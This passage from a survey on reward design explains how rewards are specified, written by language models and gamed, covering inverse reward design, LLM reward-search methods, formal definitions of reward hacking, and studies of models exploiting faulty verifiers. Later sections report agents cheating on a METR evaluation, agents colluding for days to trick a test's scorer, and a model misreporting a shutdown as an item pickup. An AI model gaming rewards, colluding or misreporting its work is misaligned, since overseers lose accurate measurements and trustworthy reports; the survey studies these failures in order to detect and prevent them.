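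On the grid, a λ of 0.1 worked best. Smaller values did not correct the behaviour within 50 rounds, and 0.2 worked more slowly than 0.1, perhaps because it also penalised good actions. The researchers found the best values by comparing results with the correct reward, which a real user wouldn't have.

The feedback in these tests came from a program instead of people. The program marked the bad behaviour by a fixed rule and always gave the right reason. The results show that the method can correct a reward when the feedback is perfect, but not how well it works when people overlook mistakes or give poor reasons.

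### A written reward as evidence

ITERS can correct bad behaviour only after someone has seen it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) deals with a robot that meets something new after training, when nobody may be watching. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward on maps with only dirt and grass. The robot later encounters lava, which her reward doesn't cover, and drives straight through it.

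Their solution is to treat the written reward as evidence about what Alice wants, and not as its definition. They assume that a designer is likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the situations the designer had in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β · average true return of the behaviour it produces in training)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β (beta) expresses how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule then turns the formula round:

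P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true reward) · P(true reward)

The last term is how likely the robot considered each true reward before it saw what Alice wrote.

Suppose that the training map has two equally long routes, one across four squares of dirt and one across four squares of grass. Alice can write either "−1 per grass square" or "−1 per dirt square", and she writes the first. The robot considers three possible true rewards equally likely beforehand, and β is 1:

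| What Alice may really want | Chance that she would write "−1 per grass square" | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid grass; lava is harmless | 98.2% | 49.5% |
| Avoid grass; lava is dangerous | 98.2% | 49.5% |
| Avoid dirt | 1.8% | 0.9% |

The robot is now nearly certain about grass but has learned nothing about lava. The first two rewards lead to identical behaviour on a map without lava, so Alice's choice gives no evidence about which is right. If the training map had contained lava and the written reward had sent the robot through it, the reward in the second row would have become much less likely.

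If the robot assigns some probability to Alice liking lava and some to her disliking it, the good and bad possibilities could average out to zero, and the robot would drive through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine the method with risk-averse planning, which gives more weight to the bad possibilities, so the robot takes the long way round.

The same reasoning can prevent some gaming of the reward. In another of the paper's examples, two sensors both recognise the target during training, but the written reward depends on only one of them. On a new map, some squares look like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. A robot that literally follows the written reward goes to those squares, while the cautious robot goes to a square on which both sensors agree.

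Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that their method did substantially better than following the written reward literally in small grid worlds, including some where the robot had no sensor for lava. The exact formula is demanding to compute because it requires finding the best behaviour for every reward that Alice could have written, so they had to approximate it. Another drawback is that a cautious robot will also avoid new things that are harmless.

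### One reward for each environment

The same formula can make a reward easier to write in the first place. Designers usually look for one reward that works in all their test environments, and a change that fixes one environment often breaks another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward for each environment and then combine them. The probability of a possible true reward is its starting probability multiplied by the chance that the designer would have written each of the separate rewards:

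P(true reward | all written rewards) ∝ P(true reward) · P(written reward 1 | true reward) · P(written reward 2 | true reward) · …

A home robot, for example, must keep its arm away from people's heads and from vases. In a room with no vase, the designer can choose any weight for vases because it makes no difference, so the formula uses only rooms with vases to estimate that weight.

Ratner and colleagues tested this with 30 people on a grid and 60 on a simulated robot arm, all recruited online. Everyone used both methods. On average, people took 51.4% less time with separate rewards and rated them 84.6% higher for ease of use. *Regret*, the amount by which the robot's true return in new environments falls short of the best possible, was 69.8% lower with separate rewards.

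Follow-up tests on the grid found smaller gains overall: the method took 25.7% less time and led to 43.6% less regret. It helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five types of terrain. With all five in every environment, the designer still had to balance everything at once, and with only two, either method was easy. The time savings were clear with five environments but not with three, seven or nine.

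Participants could see the path they were supposed to produce, so they never had to decide what the robot should do. A real designer has to decide this, and may decide inconsistently in different rooms. The experiments show that people find it easier to turn a known behaviour into numbers one environment at a time, but they don't test how people choose the behaviour.

### Choosing the next test

A designer can't check every environment, and the ones that reveal a fault may not look difficult. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a program that searches for them. After the designer writes a reward, the program uses the inverse reward design formula to collect many possible true rewards. It then looks through candidate environments for the one where the designer's next answer should most reduce its uncertainty about the true reward. The designer revises the reward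 for that environment, and the process repeats.

If all the possible true rewards lead to the same behaviour in an environment, the designer's answer can't show which is right. The program therefore gives priority to environments where they lead to different behaviour, and the current reward often fails in these environments.

In the test task, a simulated car had to merge into the left lane among other cars and traffic cones. With simulated designers, the method improved the reward faster than picking environments at random or picking the most crowded ones. One environment it suggested was a road with only two other cars, where the current reward made the car crash.

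He and Dragan also asked 14 robotics experts from their institution to design rewards over four rounds with each method. They counted violations such as collisions, leaving the road and stopping. The rewards designed with the program's suggestions led to the fewest violations. Some of the suggested environments revealed faults that these counts would have missed, such as a car that narrowly avoided a collision.

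The program can only propose situations that its simulator can produce. It also needs a lot of computation, because it must plan a route for every possible reward in every candidate environment. He and Dragan planned routes directly with a known model of the car. They say it is still an open problem to combine the method efficiently with reinforcement learning, where each plan could require a full training run.

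### When a question is worth asking

A system can also query people when its estimate of what they want is uncertain. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) builds on Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' formula by having the designer choose between two reward functions. Gajcin and colleagues object that the designer then has to understand how each reward would affect behaviour, and that the program has to be given every relevant component beforehand. Comparing clips avoids the first problem, because people only have to judge what they see.

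A question is worth asking only if the answer could change what the system does. Suppose a shortcut through lava would save a robot 6 points if the lava is harmless but lose it 30 if the lava is dangerous, and the robot considers both equally likely. Without asking, it should take the long way round. If it asks, it has a 50% chance of learning that the lava is harmless and saving 6 points, so the question is worth 3 points on average. If the robot is already 99% sure that the lava is dangerous, the question is worth only 0.06 points, too little to justify interrupting someone.

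Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models at once and asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most. In some tasks this worked worse than choosing clips at random, so uncertainty alone is not a sufficient reason to ask a question. They suggest choosing questions by the expected value of the answer instead, which is close to what He and Dragan's program does.

The same calculation applies to a language model with an incomplete description of its task. In the earlier example, the tests require a hidden function name. A model that could always repair the fault would pass 5% of the time if it guessed the name, and every time if it could ask for it. But if the tests accepted any name, asking would only take up the user's time.

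## Letting a language model write and revise the reward

Learning from comparisons and corrections reduces what a designer has to write, but somebody still has to revise the reward when training goes wrong. A language model that can write code can do much of this work. It writes several rewards from a description of the task, a program trains a policy on each, and the language model revises the best reward based on the results. How well this works depends largely on who or what scores the results.

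### One round on the button task

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* divides each round into five stages. The eight rewards in the earlier button experiment came from a recorded run of Eureka, the method of Ma and colleagues, which went as follows:

1. **Generation.** The language model read a description of the task and information about the simulator, but not the reward that comes with it. It wrote eight rewards as Python functions.
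2. **Verification.** A program checked that each function ran.
3. **Training.** The learning algorithm trained one policy on each reward.
4. **Evaluation.** The policies' success rates ranged from 0% to 89%.
5. **Selection.** Eureka kept the best reward and dropped the other seven. It then showed the language model how each part of that reward, such as the points for reaching the button and for pressing it, had changed during training. The language model used this to write a revised version.

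All eight programs worked, so a check for errors could not have separated the best reward from the worst.

Seeing the value of each part of the reward helps the language model locate a fault. If the points for reaching a button climb to their maximum early in training while the points for pressing it stay at zero, the hand is stopping beside the button, and the model can give pressing more weight. A success rate of 0% could result from that fault or many others. When Ma and colleagues removed the values of the separate parts from the feedback and gave the model only the task metric, the average score on nine robot tasks fell by 28.6%.

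Training takes most of the computing time. In *REvolve*, one round of 16 driving policies took about 50 hours on 16 graphics processors, so seven rounds would take about two weeks. Scoring the candidates early in training would take less time, but early scores can mislead. *RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) copied a partly trained policy for a robot arm at a cabinet, trained the copies briefly on three different rewards and compared them. While the policy was weak, the ranking was unstable or favoured a dense reward suited to early training. Later, a reward closer to the real task ranked first. Starting with the dense reward and switching after a short warm-up raised the average peak success score from 0.215 to 0.389 over eight runs. Doubling the warm-up lost most of that gain, and results varied a lot between runs.

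### Where the feedback comes from

A *supervised* method uses the task metric during the search, while an *unsupervised* method has no access to the metric and relies on a person or another model to judge the behaviour. Besides Eureka and REvolve, the range of methods includes *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) and RDA, from *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026).

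| Method | How it chooses between rewards | Feedback to the language model | What a person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | task metric | the metric and the value of each part of the reward | describes the task and supplies the metric |
| Text2Reward | no ranking, one reward at a time | written comments | watches videos of the policy and comments |
| REvolve | people's preferences between clips | comments that people ticked | compares clips and ticks comments |
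| RDA | a vision model's ratings | ratings and reasons for each part of the task | writes the instruction |

Eureka suits tasks with a reliable test of success. Each search runs for five rounds of 16 candidate reward programs. Having 16 candidates per round protects the search against bugs. If half of all programs failed to run, the chance that a whole round failed would be 1 in 65,536. Ma and colleagues report that Eureka's rewards beat expert ones on 83% of 29 tasks. Eureka had the advantage of choosing the best of up to 80 rewards by the same metric used in the comparison, but researchers had tuned the learning algorithm's settings for the experts' rewards.

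When Eureka started from an expert's reward, the resulting reward did better on the tasks tested than either Eureka's or the expert's alone. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them. Participants in the Hungry Thirsty study had similar trouble.

*REvolve* objects that Eureka needs a metric, and anyone who can write a good metric could probably write a good reward. This objection applies to driving, where nobody has a formula for driving well, though not to the button, where success is easy to test but hard to learn from.

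### Asking people

In Text2Reward, a language model writes a reward program from an instruction and a short description, in code, of the robot and objects. If the program crashes, the language model gets the error message and tries again, which cut the error rate from 10% to nearly zero. After training, a person watches videos of the policy and says in ordinary language what to change.

In one test, the instruction was to make a four-legged robot lie down, and the robot lay on its back. The user replied that its torso should be "top down, not bottom up", and the next reward produced the right posture. The original instruction didn't specify the robot's orientation, and the user may not have thought of it before seeing the video.

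Comments can also help a policy that fails outright. On a task of stacking one cube on another, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100% when the language model had also been given an expert's reward for a similar task. Without that example, the first rewards were worse and the comments helped less. Xie and colleagues wrote the comments themselves. They could see only the videos and learning curves, but they knew far more about rewards than the general users the method is intended for.

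Ma and colleagues tried something similar when they taught a simulated humanoid to run. A person's descriptions of what was wrong with its movement replaced Eureka's automatic feedback. The humanoid ran a bit more slowly than one trained on Eureka's original best reward, but its gait was safer and steadier, and a large majority of 20 people preferred it. Eureka had optimised the original reward for a metric that left out much of what people liked.

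In REvolve, people choose between rewards as well as comment on them. In each round, ten people each compared 20 pairs of clips lasting 30 to 40 seconds, for 200 comparisons in all. An Elo system, like the one used for chess players, turned the choices into ratings. The language model then either changed one part of a highly rated reward or combined the best parts of two. Unlike Eureka, which keeps only the current winner, REvolve keeps many rewards in separate groups, so a reward that loses one round can still contribute a useful part later.

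A fresh set of people then compared the best policies for driving:

| Driver | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Human | 1,586 |
| REvolve, with human feedback | 1,575 |
| REvolve, with a hand-written metric | 1,529 |
| Eureka, with human feedback | 1,499 |
| Eureka, with a hand-written metric | 1,411 |
| Expert's reward | 1,397 |

On the usual Elo scale, the 11-point gap at the top means people would prefer the human driver about 52% of the time. They would prefer REvolve's policy to the expert's about 74% of the time. Human feedback helped both methods, but each search ran with only two random starts.

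The clips also made the driving look more robust than it was. When the researchers trained a new policy on REvolve's best reward in heavier traffic, it lasted an average of 135 steps, while the human completed all 1,000. The policy still scored 0.68 on their hand-written metric, close to the human's 0.75, which supports their point that good driving is hard to put into a formula.

### Asking a vision model

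People can't watch every policy in a large search, so RDA uses a model that can interpret images. The model splits the instruction into subtasks, uses recordings to rate the policy on each one from 0 to 1, and explains its ratings. RDA keeps the reward with the highest average rating, then revises both the reward and the list of subtasks.

Lee and colleagues describe a humanoid that had to walk up to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a target. Eureka's policy threw the package instead. The package reached the target, so the policy passed the success test, and Eureka's numerical feedback contained no sign that anything was wrong.

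RDA's policy also went wrong at first, by leaning on the package with its torso. The vision model gave the hand-contact subtask 0.5 and noted that the hands weren't placed firmly. The revised reward multiplied the points for forward motion by the weaker of the two hands' contact scores:

forward reward = points for moving the package · min(left-hand contact, right-hand contact)

If the left hand scores 0.9 and the right 0.1, the average is 0.5 but the minimum is 0.1, so the robot loses nine tenths of its forward reward. Throwing the package earns nothing once both hands have let go.

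The package reliably reached its target within the first two rounds, but alignment with the instruction was only 0.30 at that point. Further rounds raised alignment to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka. Across four humanoid tasks, alignment averaged 0.70 for RDA and 0.47 for Eureka, although Eureka had a slightly higher success rate. The two methods performed similarly on 12 shorter tabletop tasks.

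Most of the gain in alignment came from the visual analysis of behaviour. On two tasks, adding this analysis to a version of Eureka that reused earlier policies raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82. Splitting the task into subtasks then added only 0.02, though it also raised the success rate from 0.83 to 1.

However, another vision model, GPT-4.1, produced the alignment scores. If vision models make the same mistakes, RDA could learn behaviour that both models wrongly rate as aligned. The thrown package is a convincing example because anyone can see what went wrong, but the average scores need checking against people's judgements.

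### Comparing the methods on equal terms

These studies used different language models, tasks and training budgets, so their results don't show which method is best. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, from researchers at Edinburgh and Anthropic, introduces a common framework called BIRD and implements 14 published methods in it. It compares six of them (Eureka, REvolve, RDA, RF-Agent, R* and CARD) on up to 21 robot tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. Each search trained 40 policies in five rounds of eight, except CARD's, which trained four.

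The supervised methods usually used the *reference reward*, the dense reward supplied with each simulator, as their ranking signal. On Meta-World, which includes the button task, they used the success test. REvolve also used these automatic signals, so the comparison tests its search but not its use of human preferences.

REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks and came behind RDA on the fourth. No other method consistently beat the rest. CARD came last, but did better than would be expected with about a tenth of the others' training. It writes one reward per round and, where possible, first checks that the reward ranks successful attempts above failed ones. A designer can make a similar check by hand with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient.

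Later rounds brought smaller gains. The researchers think this is because most of the rewards are weighted sums, and the language model mostly adjusts the weights. On Meta-World, they also compared generating 16 candidate rewards all at once with generating 16 over several rounds with feedback. Several rounds worked better on three harder tasks and made little difference on the other seven. Ma and colleagues had found a clearer benefit from feedback, with two rounds of 16 candidates beating 32 generated in a single round without it.

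### Thirty design choices and two simple recipes

The researchers then switched on 30 design choices, one at a time, in whichever of Eureka, RDA and CARD could use them. They ran each version on nine tasks with five random starts. Only four choices clearly helped:

- testing the version of the policy that scored highest on its own reward during training, which may not be the last version
- giving the language model a summary of the results
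- ranking rewards by task success
- including the last four turns of the conversation in the language model's instructions.

If all 30 choices were useless, about one would still appear to help by chance at the usual 95% level, so most of these four probably do help. The other 26 may also include choices that help in some settings. Feedback on each part of the reward showed no clear benefit here, although removing it had hurt Eureka badly in Ma and colleagues' experiment. Advice on reward engineering didn't clearly help either, nor did keeping separate groups of rewards, as REvolve does.

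The researchers next tried 24 combinations of choices, starting from RDA, on four Meta-World tasks. The result, ERA-U, makes five changes to RDA. The language model explains its design before writing the code, and the search tests each policy at its best point in training. The vision model gives continuous scores and receives the simulator's readings as well as the images. The search keeps its current best reward until another beats it. A variant, ERA-S, is the same as ERA-U except that it ranks rewards by the reference reward instead of the vision model's ratings.

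ERA-S ranked first overall and ERA-U second. The order stayed the same when the researchers left out every task they had used during development. ERA-S clearly beat REvolve and ERA-U clearly beat RDA, but ERA-U's lead over REvolve seems to have been small. ERA-U doesn't use the task metric while it searches for a reward, but the researchers did use task success to choose the recipe, so a designer with no metric couldn't have tuned the method in the same way.

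The experiments covered only robot control and didn't vary the language model, but they are still a good reason to try a simple method first. The recipes' scores don't show whether the robots behaved as intended, so the researchers also watched the videos.

### What two people saw

Two of the researchers rated 257 clips without knowing which method had produced each one. For most clips, they rated separately whether the robot completed the task and whether it did so naturally, meaning in the way they expected. The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark's scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The correlation measures how well the two rankings agree, on the same scale as Kendall's tau.

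| Tasks | Correlation | Average benchmark score | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| MuJoCo (simple moving robots) | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assistax (helping a person) | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| HumanoidBench (walking and crawling) | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The two weak correlations seem to have different causes. On Assistax, people were more generous than the benchmark. The arm reached the person and held a plausible pose, but the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool was touching the right place. On HumanoidBench, people were much harsher, because the reference reward gave high scores to movements that people didn't regard as walking or crawling.

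Nine of the 67 humanoid policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. To check whether training was the cause, the researchers programmed two movements by hand, hopping while facing backwards and rocking in place. Both earned about as much as the trained policies. The problem is therefore the reference reward, and a search that ranks rewards by it will keep finding unnatural movements.

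On Assistax, one policy for scratching an itch scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the person's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. A video of the arm in position might not reveal the force.

The study is small, and both raters had helped to build the system. They agreed fairly well on completion, with a correlation of 0.83 on only 24 shared clips, but less well on naturalness, with a correlation of 0.54 on only 17. The correlation for Assistax is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.76. The backward hopping and the crushing force are stronger evidence because they don't depend on fine differences in ratings.

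The researchers also had Claude Opus 5 rate completion. For low-scoring policies, its ratings matched people's. For high-scoring policies, the average distance between its ratings and the benchmark score nearly doubled to about 0.42, while the distance for people's ratings stayed near 0.23. Some of the model's distance may reflect faults in the benchmark. But if it mostly reflects the model's errors, a search that relies on these ratings will get worse at choosing between policies as they improve.

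### What remains for the designer

A language model can take over writing the code and trying different weights, which took up most of the hour in the Hungry Thirsty study. The designer still has to say how the robot should do the task, since "Move the package to the target" allows the robot to throw it. Text2Reward and RDA can revise a reward in response to human or automated feedback, but they can't add a preference that is missing from both the instruction and the feedback.

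The designer also has to make sure the judge can see the relevant facts. In the benchmark, the vision model received 20 images from each attempt. An Assistax attempt lasts 1,000 steps, so about 50 steps pass between images, and a brief blow could fall between two of them. More images would help, but even a complete video doesn't measure force. The researchers also found inaccurate task descriptions and camera angles that hid the outcome, and noticed the bad angles only because people looked at clips the vision model had already scored.

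For the scratching task, the designer could put a maximum force in the instruction, record the highest force in every attempt and give that number to the judge along with the images. Making the maximum a constraint in training would be safer still, because enforcing it wouldn't depend on the judge. Before starting a search, the designer can show the judge a few deliberately bad attempts, such as a humanoid hopping backwards, and fix the judge or its inputs if the ratings are high.

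## How objectives are gamed, and which measures reveal it

Showing a judge a few bad attempts before training helps, but a learner will try far more behaviours than the designer can think of. A bicycle that rides in circles and a humanoid that hops backwards both earned high rewards, and nobody had planned for either. To notice such behaviour, the designer needs a second measure and must know what that measure can miss.

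### A formal definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They compare the *true reward*, which expresses what the designer wants, with a *proxy*, the reward that the designer trains on. The two are *hackable* if there are two policies, A and B, such that:

proxy return of A < proxy return of B, while true return of A > true return of B

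Moving from A to B raises the training score and makes the behaviour worse.

In one example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room adds 1 to the true reward. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, the proxy and true reward are a hackable pair, because cleaning the attic alone earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms but half the true reward. If the proxy rewards cleaning both the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, because no set of rooms earns more proxy reward but less true reward than another.

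That changes if the robot can act randomly. Suppose policy A always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the attic on 40% of its attempts, while policy B cleans only the attic, on 50% of its attempts. The proxy gives 0.4 to A and 0.5 to B, but their true returns are 1.4 and 0.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy reward can nearly always be hacked, meaning that some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. If the learner may choose any policy, including random ones, the only exceptions are when both rewards rank all policies identically or when one of them gives every policy the same return. A policy's return is the sum of each reward times how often the policy earns it, and a policy can change these frequencies by small amounts in many directions. Unless the two rewards weigh the changes in the same proportions, some small change raises one return and lowers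 the other. The result still holds for policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, and for policies that are nearly deterministic.

Adding a potential-based reward is safe by this standard, because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Most other simplifications are not.

The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, a Markov reward, and a continuous range of policies. For any finite set of policies, such as all those that never act at random, Skalse and colleagues prove that some useful unhackable proxy exists, although the designer still has to find it.

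The definition is strict, as they acknowledge. It counts every reversal, however small or unlikely, including harmless ones, where a policy scores badly on the proxy but very well on the true reward. In their example, a robot that is learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change by accident. A hackable proxy may therefore never cause trouble in practice. But a designer can't expect to write a proxy that is safe under any amount of training, and has to limit the training or check the resulting policy.

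### Worse than ordinary behaviour

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines gaming relative to a *base policy*, which represents the behaviour the designer had in mind, such as a model of how people normally drive. A reward counts as a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Gaming occurs when a policy trained on the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy.

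One example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars travel among human drivers. The designer wants short journeys and rewards high average speed, because among ordinary drivers higher speeds usually mean shorter journeys. But the trained cars block the slip roads on to the motorway. Traffic on the motorway then flows freely, which raises the average speed, while the journeys of the cars stuck behind them become arbitrarily long.

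This definition excludes proxies that were never sensible and does not count small reversals. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts it for a proof and likewise calls it less strict than Skalse and colleagues' version. However, the definition can miss gaming by a policy that has also improved. For example, a language model that solves more problems than before but cheats on many others may still beat the base policy.

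### More capable learners

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether better learners make gaming worse. They built four simulated environments with faulty rewards and varied the learner's ability by changing the size of its model, how finely it could choose its actions, how noisy its observations were and how long it trained. Skalse and colleagues count nine settings in the study, five of which led to gaming.

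More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than less capable ones. In some cases, behaviour was acceptable up to a certain level of ability, above which the true reward dropped sharply. A designer who tests a reward on a small model or early in training may therefore miss a fault that appears later. Pan and colleagues proposed detecting abnormal policies as a separate task and offered several simple detectors.

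### A verifier that checks two digits

Language models trained on verified answers face the same problem whenever the verifier accepts wrong work. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) gives a small example from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A model has to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checks only the last two digits of the answer. Each question contains a hint with a wrong beginning and the right last two digits, so copying the hint earns full marks.

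The researchers first trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, on a mixture of 30% right answers, 30% wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and 40% answers that it rejects. They then trained it with GRPO for 20 rounds. On new questions, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but 2.2% were right.

The hint makes cheating unusually easy in this experiment, so the gap between the two numbers may not be typical. In a set of simpler choice problems, the effect of training depended on how many of the accepted answers were wrong at the start. When 10% were wrong, training improved both the verifier's score and the share of right answers. At 30%, the share of right answers rose for a while and then fell. At 50%, it fell throughout training.

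The verifier gives the same reward to right answers and to wrong answers it accepts. As accepted wrong answers become more common, they contribute more to each update, which can make them more common still. Moya and colleagues identify a second cause of gaming. Changes that make right answers more likely than rejected ones can also favour wrong answers that the verifier accepts. This effect can also work in the opposite direction and slow the gaming.

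### Boats that never finish a lap

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, small grid games designed in 2017 to expose faulty objectives. In each game, the learner sees one reward, while a hidden score measures what the designer wants.

In Boat Race, the boat should complete laps of a circuit, and it earns a reward for crossing certain tiles in the right direction. Çağatan and Zhao used GRPO to train four Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and all four learned to step back and forth over a single tile. For the two largest models, the visible reward rose to about 22 while the hidden score ended near 0, compared with about 50 for completing laps.

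Before training, these models scored poorly on both measures, so the gap came from training. But the hidden score seems to have stagnated more than fallen, so the result may not count as gaming under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. The loop is also not the best policy under the visible reward, since completing laps would earn about 50 on that too. The bicycle earned more reward by circling than by riding to the goal, whereas the boats settled into a poor policy early and never tried a lap.

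In another of the games, a penalty for taking a shortcut applies only while a supervisor is present. Çağatan and Zhao tried giving credit for individual steps, instructing the model to explore and letting it see more of its own past moves, but it still took the shortcut. A bonus for varied output either changed nothing or made the models incoherent. GRPO can only reinforce behaviour that appears in the group, and none of these changes supplies an example of the intended behaviour, which helps to explain why they failed. Using a larger model did not remove the problem either. In the better runs of the supervisor game, the visible reward exceeded the hidden score by about 15 points at both 7 billion and 14 billion parameters. The largest models had not finished training on these two games.

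### Rewarding a claim that nobody can check

Some verifiers can confirm one answer but not its opposite. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) considers a model that must say whether a program is correct. A test can confirm the answer "buggy" if the model gives an input on which the program fails, but no test can prove the answer "correct". Rewarding "correct" without proof therefore also rewards that answer on buggy programs whose faults the tests miss.

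Suppose "correct" always earns b, while "buggy" earns r if the example works, which happens with probability p. On a buggy program, bluffing pays b and an honest attempt pays p·r on average. Honesty therefore pays better when:

p · r / b > 1

One of their models found a working example in 73.5% of its attempts before this training. If the rewards are equal, the expected reward is 1 for bluffing and 0.735 for honesty. The reward for an honest answer therefore has to be at least 1.36 times as large for honesty to match bluffing.

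In the experiments on program checking, logic puzzles and school mathematics, no run with a ratio above 1 ended with the model bluffing nearly all the time. Some runs with ratios slightly below 1 also avoided this, because the model got better at finding proofs before bluffing became dominant. Too high a ratio causes the opposite fault. At a ratio of 3, two code models judged only 45% and 52% of the correct programs to be correct.

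At values just above 1, honesty fell, nearly to zero on code, and then recovered. At first, updates on correct programs pushed the model towards answering "correct" everywhere. A designer who watched only the first part of such a run would have thought the reward had failed.

### Gaming that spreads

Moya and colleagues' review of earlier work reports that gaming learned in training can spread to other behaviour. It cites a 2024 study of *reward tampering*, in which a model interferes with the process that calculates its reward, and Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025), which concerns broader misbehaviour.

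If a model learns to cheat on a coding test, repairing the test may not be enough. The designer also has reason to check the model on tasks unrelated to coding, and perhaps to go back to a copy saved before the cheating began.

### A score that depends on who counts as cheating

Gaming can also spoil the measurement of a finished model. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a test of more than 100 programming tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day (METR, 2026). The test estimates a *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software.

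The estimate depends on what happens to those attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR usually counts cheating as failure. This gives the lowest figure, which may still be too high if some cheating escaped detection, or too low if the model could have completed some of those tasks honestly. Excluding the cheating attempts removed the data for several long tasks, and R&D World reports a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication, so it was not entirely independent.

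METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents found a universal cheat for a test called ExploitGym within four hours, then worked together for days to trick its scorer into accepting cheats.

### Rewarded, limited or only watched

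An auxiliary metric is any measure besides the task metric. The designer can penalize it, limit it, or only record it. Take the peak force of the robot arm that scratched a person's itch. If the reward subtracts points for force, the arm will press hard whenever doing so gains more points than it loses. If the designer sets a limit, training pushes the force down until it is under the limit, after which the force has little effect on training. If the designer only records the force, training does not directly reward changing it.

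How force readings are used in training also affects what later readings mean. If training penalized force, a low reading shows that the penalty reduced the measured force. It doesn't show that the arm is gentle, because the arm may have learned to press where the sensor can't register it. Readings just under a force limit show that the limit worked as intended. Force that stays low without being rewarded is better evidence that the arm has learned to do the task gently.

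Here is an invented example of a watched metric. A model learns to write programs, and its reward is 1 if a program passes a set of visible tests. The designer also has hidden tests for 400 other problems, which never affect the reward. For these problems, the table gives the share of programs that pass the visible tests and the share that pass both sets:

| Training step | Pass visible tests | Pass both | Share of accepted programs that fail the hidden tests |
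|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 28% | 7% |
| 100 | 45% | 40% | 11% |
| 200 | 58% | 47% | 19% |
| 300 | 70% | 48% | 31% |
| 400 | 82% | 41% | 50% |
| 500 | 91% | 30% | 67% |

The share of programs that pass both is:

share that pass visible tests · (1 − share of those that fail the hidden tests)

Up to step 300, the first factor grows fast enough to offset the second. After that it no longer does, which meets the condition Moya and colleagues derive for reward to rise while correctness falls.

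The designer should stop at step 400. With 400 problems, chance typically moves the difference between two such percentages by about 3.5 points, so a fall of 7 points is probably real. The designer should then go back to the policy saved at step 300 and read the programs that pass only the visible tests. The scores at step 300 were already a warning, because the visible score had risen 12 points since step 200 and the stricter score only 1.

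Training can resume after a stop, since some of Bottman and Oblomkov's runs recovered from a deep fall. If the designer can identify a temporary cause and predict when the measure should start to recover, it is reasonable to continue training a saved copy for a while. Otherwise, more training on the same reward is likely to widen the gap.

The two definitions also classify this example differently. The policy at step 500 still passes both sets of tests more often than the original model (30% versus 28%), so Laidlaw and colleagues' definition does not count it as gaming if the original model is the base policy. Skalse and colleagues' definition does cover the fall from 48% to 30%.

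### What each check catches

Hidden tests are good at exposing answers that fit only the visible tests. Moya and colleagues describe an experiment in which models had to infer a general rule from labelled examples. After training, the models often just listed each example's label, and the verifier accepted this because it checked only those examples. Testing a model on a few unseen examples would reveal that it had no rule. But hidden tests can't reveal a fault that their author didn't think to test for. If neither the visible nor the hidden tests measure running time, a slow program will pass both.

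An agent can also get a good hidden score by accident. One of the gridworlds contains a tile that may shut the agent down, and the hidden score is high if the agent doesn't avoid the shutdown. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored about 41, roughly the maximum, but Çağatan and Zhao found that its reasoning had misidentified the tile as an object to collect. The model walked onto the tile, shut down, and then described the object as picked up. The same model might behave differently on a map with a clearer label.

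Logging each term in the reward separately helps when one term dominates the others. If the points for approaching a button keep rising while the points for pressing it stay at zero, the designer can see which terms to examine. In Boat Race, though, the reward for crossing tiles would look normal in any log, so the designer would also have to count laps.

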